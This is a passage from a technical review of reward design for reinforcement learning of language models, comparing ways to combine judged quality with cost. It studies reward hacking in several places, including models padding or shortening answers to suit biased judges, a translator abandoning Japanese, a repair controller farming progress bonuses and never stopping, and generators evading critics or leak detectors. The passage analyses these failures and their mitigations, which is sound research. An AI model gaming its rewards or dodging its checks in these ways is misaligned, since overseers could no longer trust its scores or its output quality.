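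Rescaling compares scores by their ratio, so the result depends on where the judge's scale puts zero, even when all scores are positive. In the example, the long answer wins only if its score is at least 1.31 times the short one's. If a lenient judge added 0.3 to both, the short answer would score 0.7 and the long one 0.9, and after rescaling the short answer would win by 0.67 to 0.66. Adding a constant to every score therefore favours brevity under rescaling, whereas under subtraction GRPO cancels the constant.

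GRPO's normalisation also weakens the protection for poor outputs. Li and colleagues argue that the pressure to be short almost disappears when scores are near zero, which is true of the rewards but not necessarily of the advantages. If both answers score 0.1, their rewards are 0.096 and 0.074, but normalisation gives them the same advantages as if both had scored 0.9. The protection is complete only when every score in the group is exactly zero, which happens often with an answer key but rarely with a graded judge.

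### What GR3 achieved

Li and colleagues show that GR3 is equivalent to a gate on pass/fail tasks, so its results in mathematics are further evidence for gating. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B solved 52.4% of AIME 2024 problems, with answers averaging 13,213 tokens. It solved 57.1% with an average of 11,079 tokens after ordinary GRPO, and 60.1% with an average of 7,923 tokens after GR3. On programming tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR3 scored 0.8 and 0.2 points below the one trained with GRPO.

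The chat experiments are more relevant to subjective tasks because a reward model scored the answers. The results come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which other language models compare answers. Only the AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
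| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO roughly doubled the length of the answers, which Li and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias towards long ones. GR3 kept the gains without most of the extra length. This is good evidence that rescaling can control padding, because the benchmarks did not use the training reward model as a judge. However, any length penalty counteracts a bias towards long answers, and the experiments did not include a judge that overrates short ones.

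The penalty strength, α, was 0.33 in mathematics and programming but 0.00133 in chat, about 250 times smaller. At the chat value, the 900-token answer in the example would need to score only 0.2% higher than the short one to win. Surprisingly, such a small penalty halved the length of the answers compared with GRPO.

The sigmoid may explain why length first rose and then fell during training. Answers that beat the reference by 2 and 3 points on the reward model's scale score 0.881 and 0.953, a gap large enough that the better answer easily wins even if it is longer. Answers that beat it by 6 and 7 points score 0.9975 and 0.9991, so close together that the shorter answer wins even if it is worse. The length penalty would then have little effect until most answers were far better than the reference. Training would also have neglected differences in quality among the best answers.

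Li and colleagues choose α in a short calibration run at the start of training. They pick the largest value at which an answer with the group's highest score and average length would almost always have a non-negative advantage. If the judge is biased, this protects the answer the judge rates highest, whether or not it is the best one.

The choice of α still matters when answers can be checked against an answer key. In mathematics training with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, an α of 1 shortened answers on MATH-500 from 5,399 tokens to 848 and lowered accuracy slightly, from 83.9% to 83.0%. An α of 0.33 shortened answers to 2,214 tokens and raised accuracy to 89.3%. The group's mean length also shrinks as the model writes less, so a reward based on that mean keeps favouring further cuts, as ACOER's budget does.

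One weakness is that long correct answers can get negative advantages when most answers in their group are correct. Li and colleagues claim that this will happen to some long correct answers however small α is, even when only 15 of 16 answers are correct. In fact, it holds for every α only when all 16 are correct, and Li and colleagues exclude those groups from training. With 15 correct answers of roughly average length and an α of 0.33, a correct answer gets a negative advantage if it is more than about 1.27 times the average length. With an α of 0.05, the threshold is about 2.4 times the average.

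They also tested a gate with a cut-off on the chat scores. Every cut-off gave lower task rewards than GRPO, and the answers became shorter than the untrained model's. But this gate subtracted a length penalty only from answers that scored above the cut-off, so an answer just above the cut-off earned less than an equally long one just below it. xRouter's gate instead adds a reward for success, so the experiment does not show that a bonus above a cut-off would also fail.

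### Normalising quality and cost separately

GDPO, the NVIDIA method that kept correctness rising in mathematics training with a length limit, changes GRPO's normalisation, which GR3 leaves unchanged. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then normalises the sum over the whole batch to keep it in a stable range.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two outputs and two pass/fail rewards, which could be one for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. The table gives the advantages before the batch-wide step.

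| Total rewards of the two outputs | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Separate normalisation thus reinforces an output that is both correct and short twice as strongly as one that is only short.

GDPO does not recover every distinction that GRPO loses, and one of the examples in the GDPO paper is wrong. In that example, three outputs earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would not all be zero, but the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero.

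The main benefit for a composite reward is that the weight on cost no longer cancels out when every output in a group fails. With a weight of 0.05, the advantages of a short failure and a long one shrink from ±0.71 to about ±0.035 before the batch-wide step. Success on a different problem would still contribute 0.71, so brevity no longer has as much influence as correctness.

The drawback is that information about the size of a saving is now lost in successful groups too. In a group of two outputs, saving 1 token counts as much as saving 4,500. Pass/fail length rewards such as GDPO's partly avoid this, because they give the same score to outputs on the same side of the limit. With a cost in tokens or dollars, the weight would no longer set how much reward is lost per token or dollar.

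*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, extends the argument for separate normalisation to graded rewards. It proves that outputs with the same weighted total get the same GRPO advantage, whatever mix of rewards produced that total. But if the designer chose lambda deliberately, the reward should work this way. An output with a quality of 0.80 and a cost penalty of 0.25 has the same net reward as one with 0.60 and 0.05, and the designer has declared them equally good. Separate normalisation can rank one above the other, depending on the other outputs in the group.

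### When the easy objective wins

Even with separate normalisation, models learned the easier reward first. In mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues with a length limit of 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more fully with GDPO. On AIME, all three trained models still ended below their untrained accuracy. The smallest fell from 29.8% to 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and 54.6% with GRPO.

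Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly helped, changing the share of AIME answers over the limit by less than one percentage point. The constraint clearly loosened only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers, like Netflix's correct-only bonus, except that this one favours short answers. The table gives the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| Length reward | Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
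|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition added 3.1 to 4.6 points of accuracy, and the change of normalisation added a similar 2.9 to 4.4. Only the two together were more accurate than the untrained model. The combination also allowed more long answers than GDPO without the condition, which accounts for some of the gain. For graded rewards, Liu and colleagues propose making the easy reward available only above a cut-off score. A biased judge can undermine this cut-off, as it can any other gate.

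*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, also advises making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. It lists four attempts with GDPO variants, none of which beat the gated baseline. One crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against separate normalisation itself.

### MO-GRPO and the translation that stayed in English

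*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed nearly the same change, without the batch-wide step. It describes GRPO's problem in terms of variance. If two rewards are unrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For example, if judged quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group and the cost penalty has one of 0.3, the advantage has a correlation of 0.32 with quality and 0.95 with the cost penalty. Normalising the two rewards separately makes both correlations 0.71.

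In their translation experiments, the reward for readability dominated the reward for accuracy. The models had to translate English into easily readable Japanese. BLEURT scored the accuracy of the translation, and jReadability scored how easy the Japanese was to read. When trained with GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One output, a simple English paraphrase, scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

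| Llama, English to Japanese | BLEURT | jReadability | GPT-4o-mini prefers it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, where GRPO raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%. With MO-GRPO, the share was 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the reward by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. GRPO's share dropped to 1.2%, and its win rate against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO reached 74.0% with the repaired reward. Once the designers knew about the loophole, closing it was enough to make GRPO perform nearly as well as MO-GRPO. Separate normalisation is more useful when designers don't know about a loophole, because it limits how much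 the flawed reward can dominate.

In an instruction-following experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that preferred long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for two conflicting rewards, but a model that had learned nothing would produce the same result. Quality and savings conflict in the same way if extra computation always improves quality. When the two normalised rewards are perfectly opposed and have equal weights, they cancel.

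Equal weights also ignore how reliable each reward is. Ichihara and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that weights could reflect confidence in each reward, but they did not test this. The difference in reliability is extreme when one reward is a judge's score and the other is an exact token count.

### A judge whose scores barely vary

Suppose a judge gives four stories 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. Normalising quality separately from cost turns these scores into advantages of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.5, the same as if the judge had given 0, 0, 0 and 1. Training then reinforces whatever produced the 0.01 difference, which may be random noise or a slight bias towards a confident style. If the quality and cost rewards were added before normalisation, a cost term with a larger spread would outweigh that bias, along with any real difference in quality.

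*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates, and this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the scores for one prompt have half the standard deviation of another's, the limit is four times as high, other things being equal. The result concerns a single normalised reward, so it should also apply to each reward that a designer normalises separately.

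Experiments suggest that amplifying a low-variance reward can help or hurt, depending on what the reward contains. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a reward for the model's own certainty with one for clustering and format. When the two were added together before normalisation, the clustering and format reward influenced training roughly a tenth as much as when they were normalised separately, and training deteriorated.

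*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gave language-model agents an extra reward for predictions, which caused their training to collapse under GRPO. The collapse occurred only with division by the standard deviation. Normalising the rewards separately and capping the extra reward's contribution prevented it, but the agents still did worse than comparable baselines. Performance also dropped severely in a control run that replaced the extra reward with random noise of the same variance, which the agents could not influence. A noisy judge can therefore harm training through normalisation even when it gives the model nothing to exploit.

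Ichihara and colleagues tried an alternative that avoids this amplification. They estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an earlier data set, and used those values throughout, so a group whose scores barely differ produces small advantages. The method prevented reward hacking nearly as well as MO-GRPO, but the statistics varied between types of text, which made learning unstable.

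### Quality as a floor

Lambda requires designers to decide in advance how much quality a unit of cost is worth. They may find it easier to state how good the outputs must be and let training find the price:

minimise cost, provided that measured quality ≥ floor

The usual method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, combines the two with a multiplier m. The controller minimises

cost + m × (floor − measured quality)

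and training adjusts m as it goes along:

new m = old m + step × (floor − measured quality), and never below zero

When measured quality is below the floor, m rises and quality gets more weight. For any positive m, the controller in effect maximises measured quality − (1/m) × cost, which is the composite reward with a lambda of 1/m that changes during training. Su and Cardie's adjustable length penalty worked on the same principle.

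Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026), in *PROTEUS*, built a model router of this kind. An operator specifies an accuracy target, and the router looks for the cheapest choice of models that meets it. With a step size above 1.0, the multiplier jumped erratically and destabilised training, and with one below 0.1, the router was slow to meet its targets. Bhatti et al. chose 0.4. Noise in the measurements may be one reason for the instability. At a true accuracy of 90%, the accuracy in a batch of 32 queries varies by about five points by chance, while the targets on RouterBench, one of the two benchmarks, spanned only six points, from 85% to 91%.

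The router met its accuracy target at every level tested on both benchmarks, while a rival router that also used a multiplier met its target 22% of the time. On one of the benchmarks, SPROUT, the router was within five points of the target at only 67% of levels. Since it never fell short, it must have exceeded the target by more than five points at the rest, and it probably spent more than it had to. SPROUT uses a language model to grade answers, so meeting the target there means that the model approved enough of them.

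### PALU replaces the multiplier with a switch

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, applied a quality floor to mathematical reasoning. Their method, PALU, gives each question its own token budget and tries to make it as small as possible while the model still answers correctly at least 80% of the time. They considered a gradually changing multiplier impractical for training language models and replaced it with a simple switch:

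1. The model answers each question eight times and has to stop when it reaches the budget.
2. If at least 80% of the answers are correct, the next budget for that question is smaller. The reduction is the gap between the longest correct answer and the median correct one.
3. Otherwise, the budget returns to its maximum of 16,000 tokens.

If the longest correct answer has 3,000 tokens and the median one has 1,500, a budget of 4,000 falls to 2,500. The reward depends only on correctness, so length alone cannot determine the advantages.

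On five benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B went from using 10,280 tokens per answer to 3,537, and its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. Much of the accuracy gain probably comes from reinforcement learning in general. Gao and colleagues do not report a run without the shrinking budget, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO raised the same model's score on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 39.6%. PALU's model reached 40.0% on that benchmark, so PALU's benefit is mainly the saving in tokens.

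In practice, PALU shortens answers only on questions where the model is at least 80% accurate. On the others, it restores the full budget and leaves any improvement to ordinary training, so the floor does not guarantee 80% accuracy. Dai and colleagues were similarly selective when they penalised length only on the easiest fifth of problems. Gao and colleagues also note that PALU depends on correct answers varying in length, and they tested it only with answers that a program could check.

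### What a floor does with a biased judge

A quality floor limits the damage from a small, fixed bias better than subtraction does. In the opening worked example, the cheap path has an average quality of 0.55 and the deep path 0.80. With an accurate judge and a floor of 0.75, the controller has to send 80% of tasks down the deep path. If the judge overrates the cheap path's outputs by 0.10, the controller only has to send 67%, and true quality drops to 0.72. Under subtraction, the same bias moves every task to the cheap path.

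As long as measured quality meets the floor, true quality can fall below the floor by at most the judge's average bias on the outputs the controller chooses. But training can increase this bias. If the controller finds outputs that the judge approves even though they have no useful content, it can meet the floor with true quality close to zero. The reward favours these outputs more when they cost less.

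Random errors, by contrast, can make a quality floor unreachable. With a pass/fail judge that errs on 20% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, the deep path's pass rate was only 0.68, so no mix of the two paths can reach the 0.75 floor. The multiplier keeps rising, and the controller eventually uses the deep path for every task. Under subtraction, the same errors led it to spend too little. Errors can also make a low floor too lenient. With this judge, a floor of 0.40 is met when only 33% of outputs are good.

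Some designs reverse the constraint. *Leash* (2025) and *LACONIC* (2026) maximise the task reward subject to a limit on average length. The penalty on length rises when the average exceeds the limit and falls towards zero when it stays below. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), on video reasoning, uses a similar rule with a limit of 2,500 tokens as a baseline. Because the penalty depends on a token count and not on the judge, a judge that overrates short answers cannot keep pushing it up. But the constraint does not prevent quality from falling, and the controller still exploits the judge's other biases.

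### A penalty on known exploits

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) applies a constraint directly to gaming. A simulated robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells, and it can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so hidden dirt earns as much as removed dirt. An agent trained on the sensor reading alone hid the dirt in two cells and delivered none to the bin.

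The remedy subtracts 2 points whenever the agent covers dirt and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Osei presents this as a Lagrangian penalty, but the multiplier is fixed.

| | Sensor only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cells that don't look dirty | 23 | 23 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

Osei writes that the final agent neither hid nor abandoned dirt. The claim about abandoned dirt conflicts with the paper's own accounting, which lists one unit that the agent picked up but did not deliver. The figures for the original agent are also inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a reading of 23 means the agent cleared three, but the accounting lists only two.

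The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, because half of each training batch in the penalised run came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and no comparison run used the demonstrations without the penalty. In an earlier version, the demonstrations were gradually overwritten in the agent's memory and its performance then slipped back towards the original agent's, so the penalty was evidently not enough by itself.

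The penalty covers the two exploits that Osei knew about, and it requires a way to detect them. In this small world, they are the only ways to gain reward without delivering dirt, so the penalty exactly measures the gap between the sensor reading and the true goal. Osei uses this to prove that a hard limit on the number of penalised events would guarantee a minimum level of true performance. There is no complete list of exploits for a judge of stories or advice. A penalty on the known ones would resemble the repaired reward in the translation experiment, and the model could learn to exploit a flaw that nobody had listed.

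### The rules compared

The table shows how each combination rule affects the four causes of low-cost, poor-quality outputs. Its entries are based on the experiments and on inferences from the formulas, and they assume GRPO unless the rule replaces GRPO's normalisation.

| Rule | Price too high | Random judge errors | Judge bias | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | no protection | raise the effective price on pass/fail scores | can reverse the ranking | length alone decides when all outputs have equal scores |
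| Gate on success | failures earn no savings, but cheap successes can still win too often | accepted failures earn savings | rewards bad outputs that pass | protects groups in which every output fails, not those in which every output succeeds |
| Rescaling (GR3) | lower penalty on low scores, but α still matters | can shift the balance between short and long outputs | can reverse the ranking | protects only groups in which every score is zero |
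| Separate normalisation (GDPO, MO-GRPO) | the weight keeps its effect, but the size of savings is lost | amplified when scores barely vary | small biases can be amplified | limits pressure from length to its weight |
| Floor on quality | training finds the price, but designers must choose the floor | make the floor too strict or too lenient | true quality can fall below the floor | no length-only advantages if, as in PALU, the reward has no length term |

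The rules differ most in how they handle a badly chosen cost weight and the side effects of GRPO, where a good rule can prevent a collapse. None of them corrects a biased score, so if the judge gives a poor, low-cost output 0.9, each rule rewards it as if it were good.

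## Reward designs that change how quality is measured

Other proposals change the quality score, for example by scoring progress at every step instead of only the result. In 2026, two students in a Stanford University reinforcement learning course tried this with a small controller, which then stopped finishing its work.

### A controller rewarded for signs of progress

The students' controller had about 7,000 parameters and directed repairs to faulty Python programs. It had at most 20 steps, and at each one it picked one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a new test, running the tests or stopping. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open programming model whose weights stayed fixed during training, did the editing.

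The simplest reward gave 1 point if the controller stopped with all the visible tests passing. A cost-aware version also subtracted 0.04 points per 1,000 tokens and 0.01 per test run. The progress version had no cost term and added these amounts to the simple reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each test that no longer fails | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
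| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Stopping without testing | −0.05 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Writing redundant tests | −0.02 |

The students trained five controllers with each reward, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 29 held-out problems.

| Reward | Problems passed | Model calls per problem | Actions that run tests | Actions that stop |
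|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 73.6% | 4.84 | 8–9% | 15% |
| Cost-aware | 78.2% | 3.42 | 8% | 19% |
| Progress | 0% | 9.04 | 31% | 4% |
| No controller, one model call | 79.3% | 1.00 | – | – |

All five controllers trained on the progress reward ended at zero. Four of them had passed 80 to 90% of a smaller sample early in training but later lost that ability.

Stopping earns at most 1 point and rules out further bonuses. Ten valid new tests earn 0.50 points, or 1.50 if each one catches a bug. The list also has no deduction for tests that start to fail, so repeatedly breaking and repairing the code could earn the same bonus each time. The students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the collapse still happened. Test runs made up 31% of the steps, which averaged 14.5 per problem, so their bonus came to at most 0.09 points per problem and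 the other bonuses must have mattered more.

The exact zero probably overstates the damage. With a 4% chance of stopping at each step, the controller would still have chosen to stop in more than half of the training episodes. In testing, the controller seems to have always taken its most probable action. If the tests used this version of the controller, it would never have edited or stopped.

With the simple reward, finishing the repair is the only way to earn anything. Each progress bonus adds a way to earn points without finishing, so a denser signal can be easier to game even when a program counts every event exactly. An LLM judge that scored every intermediate draft would add its own errors at each step. The students caution that they tested only one set of bonuses and that other dense rewards have not collapsed.

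They also never combined the bonuses with the cost term. At their token prices, a new 300-token test would lose 0.012 points, about a quarter of its 0.05 bonus, so adding tests would still increase the reward. Giving the bonuses only after a successful repair, as xRouter does with savings, would remove the reward for never stopping.

### Penalties for exploits that designers have seen

Extra terms can also subtract points for known tricks. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. They call their reward composite because it has several parts, but none of the parts is a resource cost. It targets two tricks, giving the answer without any reasoning and writing the reasoning outside the required block:

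reward = correctness − 0.5 × leak − 0.3 × preamble

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 when both the answer and the format are wrong. The formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format. The preamble term is a fixed amount that applies when the text before the reasoning block exceeds a word limit.

To detect a leaked answer, a small language model converts the reasoning block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program compares these numbers with those for phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the leak term equals the similarity. At a similarity of 0.8, a right answer without reasoning still earns 0.60. A model might also escape detection by adding filler, which would make the whole block less similar to the listed phrases.

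Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters each on 1,000 questions. The table shows how often their detectors found either trick in 200 test responses.

| Model and test questions | Untrained | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same question set | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, different question set | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, same question set | 3% | 11% | 6% |
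| Llama, different question set | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly worked for Qwen. For Llama, the rate fell on familiar questions but rose slightly on unfamiliar ones, where accuracy also dropped from 20% to 15%. Both changes on the unfamiliar questions are small enough to be due to chance.

These rates come from the same detectors that supplied the penalties, so a model that learned to evade the detectors would look honest. Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare responses from the penalised Llama and the untrained one, and report that people chose the penalised model more than five times as often. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their reported test statistic, which is about half the smallest value that such a split of 150 choices could produce. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training, because the untrained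 model had neither.

The questions had an answer key, and nobody has shown that the method works on subjective tasks. A length penalty would also counteract the leak penalty. If skipping 300 tokens of reasoning adds 0.40 in leak penalties and leaves accuracy unchanged, any length penalty above about 0.0013 per token makes skipping worthwhile again.

### Discounting scores that look uncertain

A list of penalties covers only the exploits on it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a warning sign instead. The method keeps several estimates of how much reward an action will bring and collects several annotators' ratings of it. It then divides the average estimate by a number that grows with both kinds of disagreement:

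score = average estimate / (1 + k × (0.5 × spread of estimates + 0.5 × spread of ratings))

The constant k sets how strongly disagreement counts. The agent chooses the action with the highest score.

The main tests used small grid worlds, where a simulated agent could walk to a goal worth 10 points or enter a trap that gave 4 points but harmed the true objective. In the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274.0. Further runs measured what each part of the method contributed.

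| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of disagreement measured but not used | 13.5 |
| Discount based on ratings only | 9 |
| Discount based on estimates only | 4 |
| Discount based on both | about 0 |

Measuring uncertainty did little until it affected the agent's choices. Even then, the agent's average true return was −4.0, which was better than ordinary learning's −19.8 but far below the 10 points for reaching the goal. Singha also reports that the gap between observed and true return fell to 3.2, but the average observed return of 9.1 and the average true return of −4.0 differ by 13.1.

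The method assumes that rewards are less accurate where annotators disagree more. This was true by design in the experiments, because the three annotators were programs and one of them rated the traps erratically. A panel of LLM judges, however, can share a bias. If every judge gives a confident style the same extra 0.10, they don't disagree about it, so the discount leaves the bias in place. On a subjective task, people may also disagree because their tastes differ, and the discount would then favour bland work.

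Singha also tested the method on two simulated walking robots, but did not test it on a language task, with an LLM judge, or with a price on resources. In a composite reward, discounting only the quality term would raise the effective price of resources. In the worked example with a shallow and a deep path, dividing both quality scores by 1.25 shrinks the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.20, which equals the deep path's extra cost. If the judges disagreed any more, the shallow path would win, even though they were equally unsure about both paths. Discounting the net reward would avoid this but would have the same problem with negative values as GR3.

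### A critic that learns to find mistakes

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, replace the overall score with a search for the worst fault. They consider an output correct only if it meets every requirement, so a single confirmed failure is enough to reject it. In their experiments with short biographies, the method works as follows:

1. A generator writes several biographies of the same person.
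2. A critic, which is also a language model, names a fact in each biography that is likely to be wrong.
3. An outside validator checks that fact against Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models train on the results, so the critic keeps looking for faults in the generator's latest outputs.

Training raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 0.653 to 0.889. Checking every fact during training gave 0.867 and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training on a fixed reward model gave only 0.723, but the other two methods had an advantage because they trained on the same fact checker that graded the test.

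Wu and colleagues also replaced parts of the method, using the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Critic does not learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Critic learns | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The fixed critic, which did not learn, led to the highest share of correct facts, but only because the generator wrote fewer facts. Anyone who looked at the share alone would have chosen the wrong version. The same weakness appeared in programming, where the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's stayed above 39%. The generator avoided detection partly by simplifying its programs or writing less.

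When the critic is good, the model already gets a higher reward for writing less. If each fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, a biography with 5 facts is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with 25 facts only 7% of the time. A penalty on tokens would add to the pressure to write less. Wu and colleagues limited this pressure by telling the model how many sentences to write. They counted the validator's checks but did not subtract them, or any other cost, from the reward.

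Both tasks are open-ended, but facts and programs can be checked against an outside source. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, where no such source exists. If an LLM judge were the validator, the critic could learn which unfair objections the judge upholds, and the generator could learn which faults the judge overlooks. In the run with random verdicts, the biographies ended up slightly worse than before training, which shows how much the method depends on the validator.

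### Using ranks instead of scores

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so their scores show which answer is better more reliably than how much better it is. *GOPO* (group ordinal policy optimization, 2026) therefore replaces GRPO with a method that discards the sizes of the scores and trains only on the order of the answers to the same prompt.

The table shows the effect on four stories. In the last row, the ranks 1 to 4 replace the scores and are normalised as in GRPO.

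| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Advantage from scores | −1.28 | +0.02 | +0.09 | +1.16 |
| Advantage from ranks | −1.16 | −0.39 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

Using ranks instead of scores makes training independent of the judge's scale. A judge that scored every story between 0.70 and 0.75 would have the same effect as one that used the whole scale, as long as both put the stories in the same order. The disadvantage is that a difference of 0.02, which may be random, can determine whether training encourages or discourages a story.

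Ranks do not remove the judge's bias either. Suppose the judge adds 0.50 to story A's score because its text includes praise for the story, which raises the score to 0.70, the second highest. The story's advantage rises to −0.11 when computed from scores and to +0.39 when computed from ranks, so in this case training reinforces the worst story only with ranks.

*GOPO* reports that its method learned faster than GRPO and that LLM judges preferred its outputs. The method also did better than GRPO on IFEval, where programs can check whether some of the instructions were followed. These results hold across several tasks, model sizes and reward models, and are closer to subjective work than the other proposals' results. However, the method makes larger updates and moves the model away from its original behaviour sooner, so the model could also start exploiting a judge's flaws sooner.

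*GOPO*'s conclusion lists no test with a cost term, and adding a cost term would create a problem. If designers subtract cost before ranking, the lowest-cost answer among several equally scored failures ranks first, however little it saves. If they rank by quality and then subtract cost, moving up one place adds the same reward whether the judge's scores differ by 0.01 or 0.30, so lambda would no longer express how much quality a saving is worth.

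### Checking the judge again as outputs change

Designers can also try to improve the judge by comparing its scores with human ratings and adjusting its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes doing this with a judge that rated software quality from 1 to 5. With the tuned instructions, the judge matched human ratings on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

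The two figures are not quite comparable, because senior engineers rated the 15 directories and a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39. If the judge matched 12 of the 15, it must have matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the mismatches among those 39 may be errors by the model that rated them. Chance could also have raised the 80% considerably, because the tuning set was so small (one passage in the paper gives its size as 10). Even so, the example shows why agreement on the cases used for tuning is poor evidence of agreement on other cases.

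Five rounds of rewriting the rubric hardly helped, with agreement on the 54 directories staying between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged. Wahi calls this the only reliable gain, but it comes from a single run and amounts to agreement on three more directories than with the original instructions.

More labels of the same kind would not be enough for a judge used in training, because training changes the outputs the judge scores. Suppose a judge passes 5% of ordinary bad answers and 90% of bad answers that are short and generic. If generic answers make up 1% of bad answers when the designers check the judge, its false-positive rate is about 6%. If training raises their share to 60%, the rate becomes 56%, although the judge has not changed. A length penalty would speed up this shift.

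Wahi saw a related change when a language model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to raise that model's score. The new instructions led the model to fill every explanation with terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects in contracts. The documents and the software ratings called for judgement, but the setup did not use reinforcement learning or include a cost term.

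Wahi lets fixed checks overrule the judge. One check reruns the test cases on the revised system and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. It reversed six changes that an LLM reviewer had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another adds a case that no system can pass honestly, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. These checks catch crude failures, but the rerun still depends on the judge wherever the judge decides what counts as a pass.

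People would therefore need to rate fresh samples of a controller's outputs during training, without seeing the judge's scores. They would need to rate cheap and expensive outputs separately, because only the difference in the judge's bias between the two affects the controller's choice. If the judge's errors on single outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an estimate of that difference from 15 ratings per path would typically be off by about 0.07. In the worked example, a difference of roughly 0.05 reverses the ranking. To distinguish a difference of that size from chance, the typical error would have to fall to 0.025, which would take about 130 ratings per path at every check.
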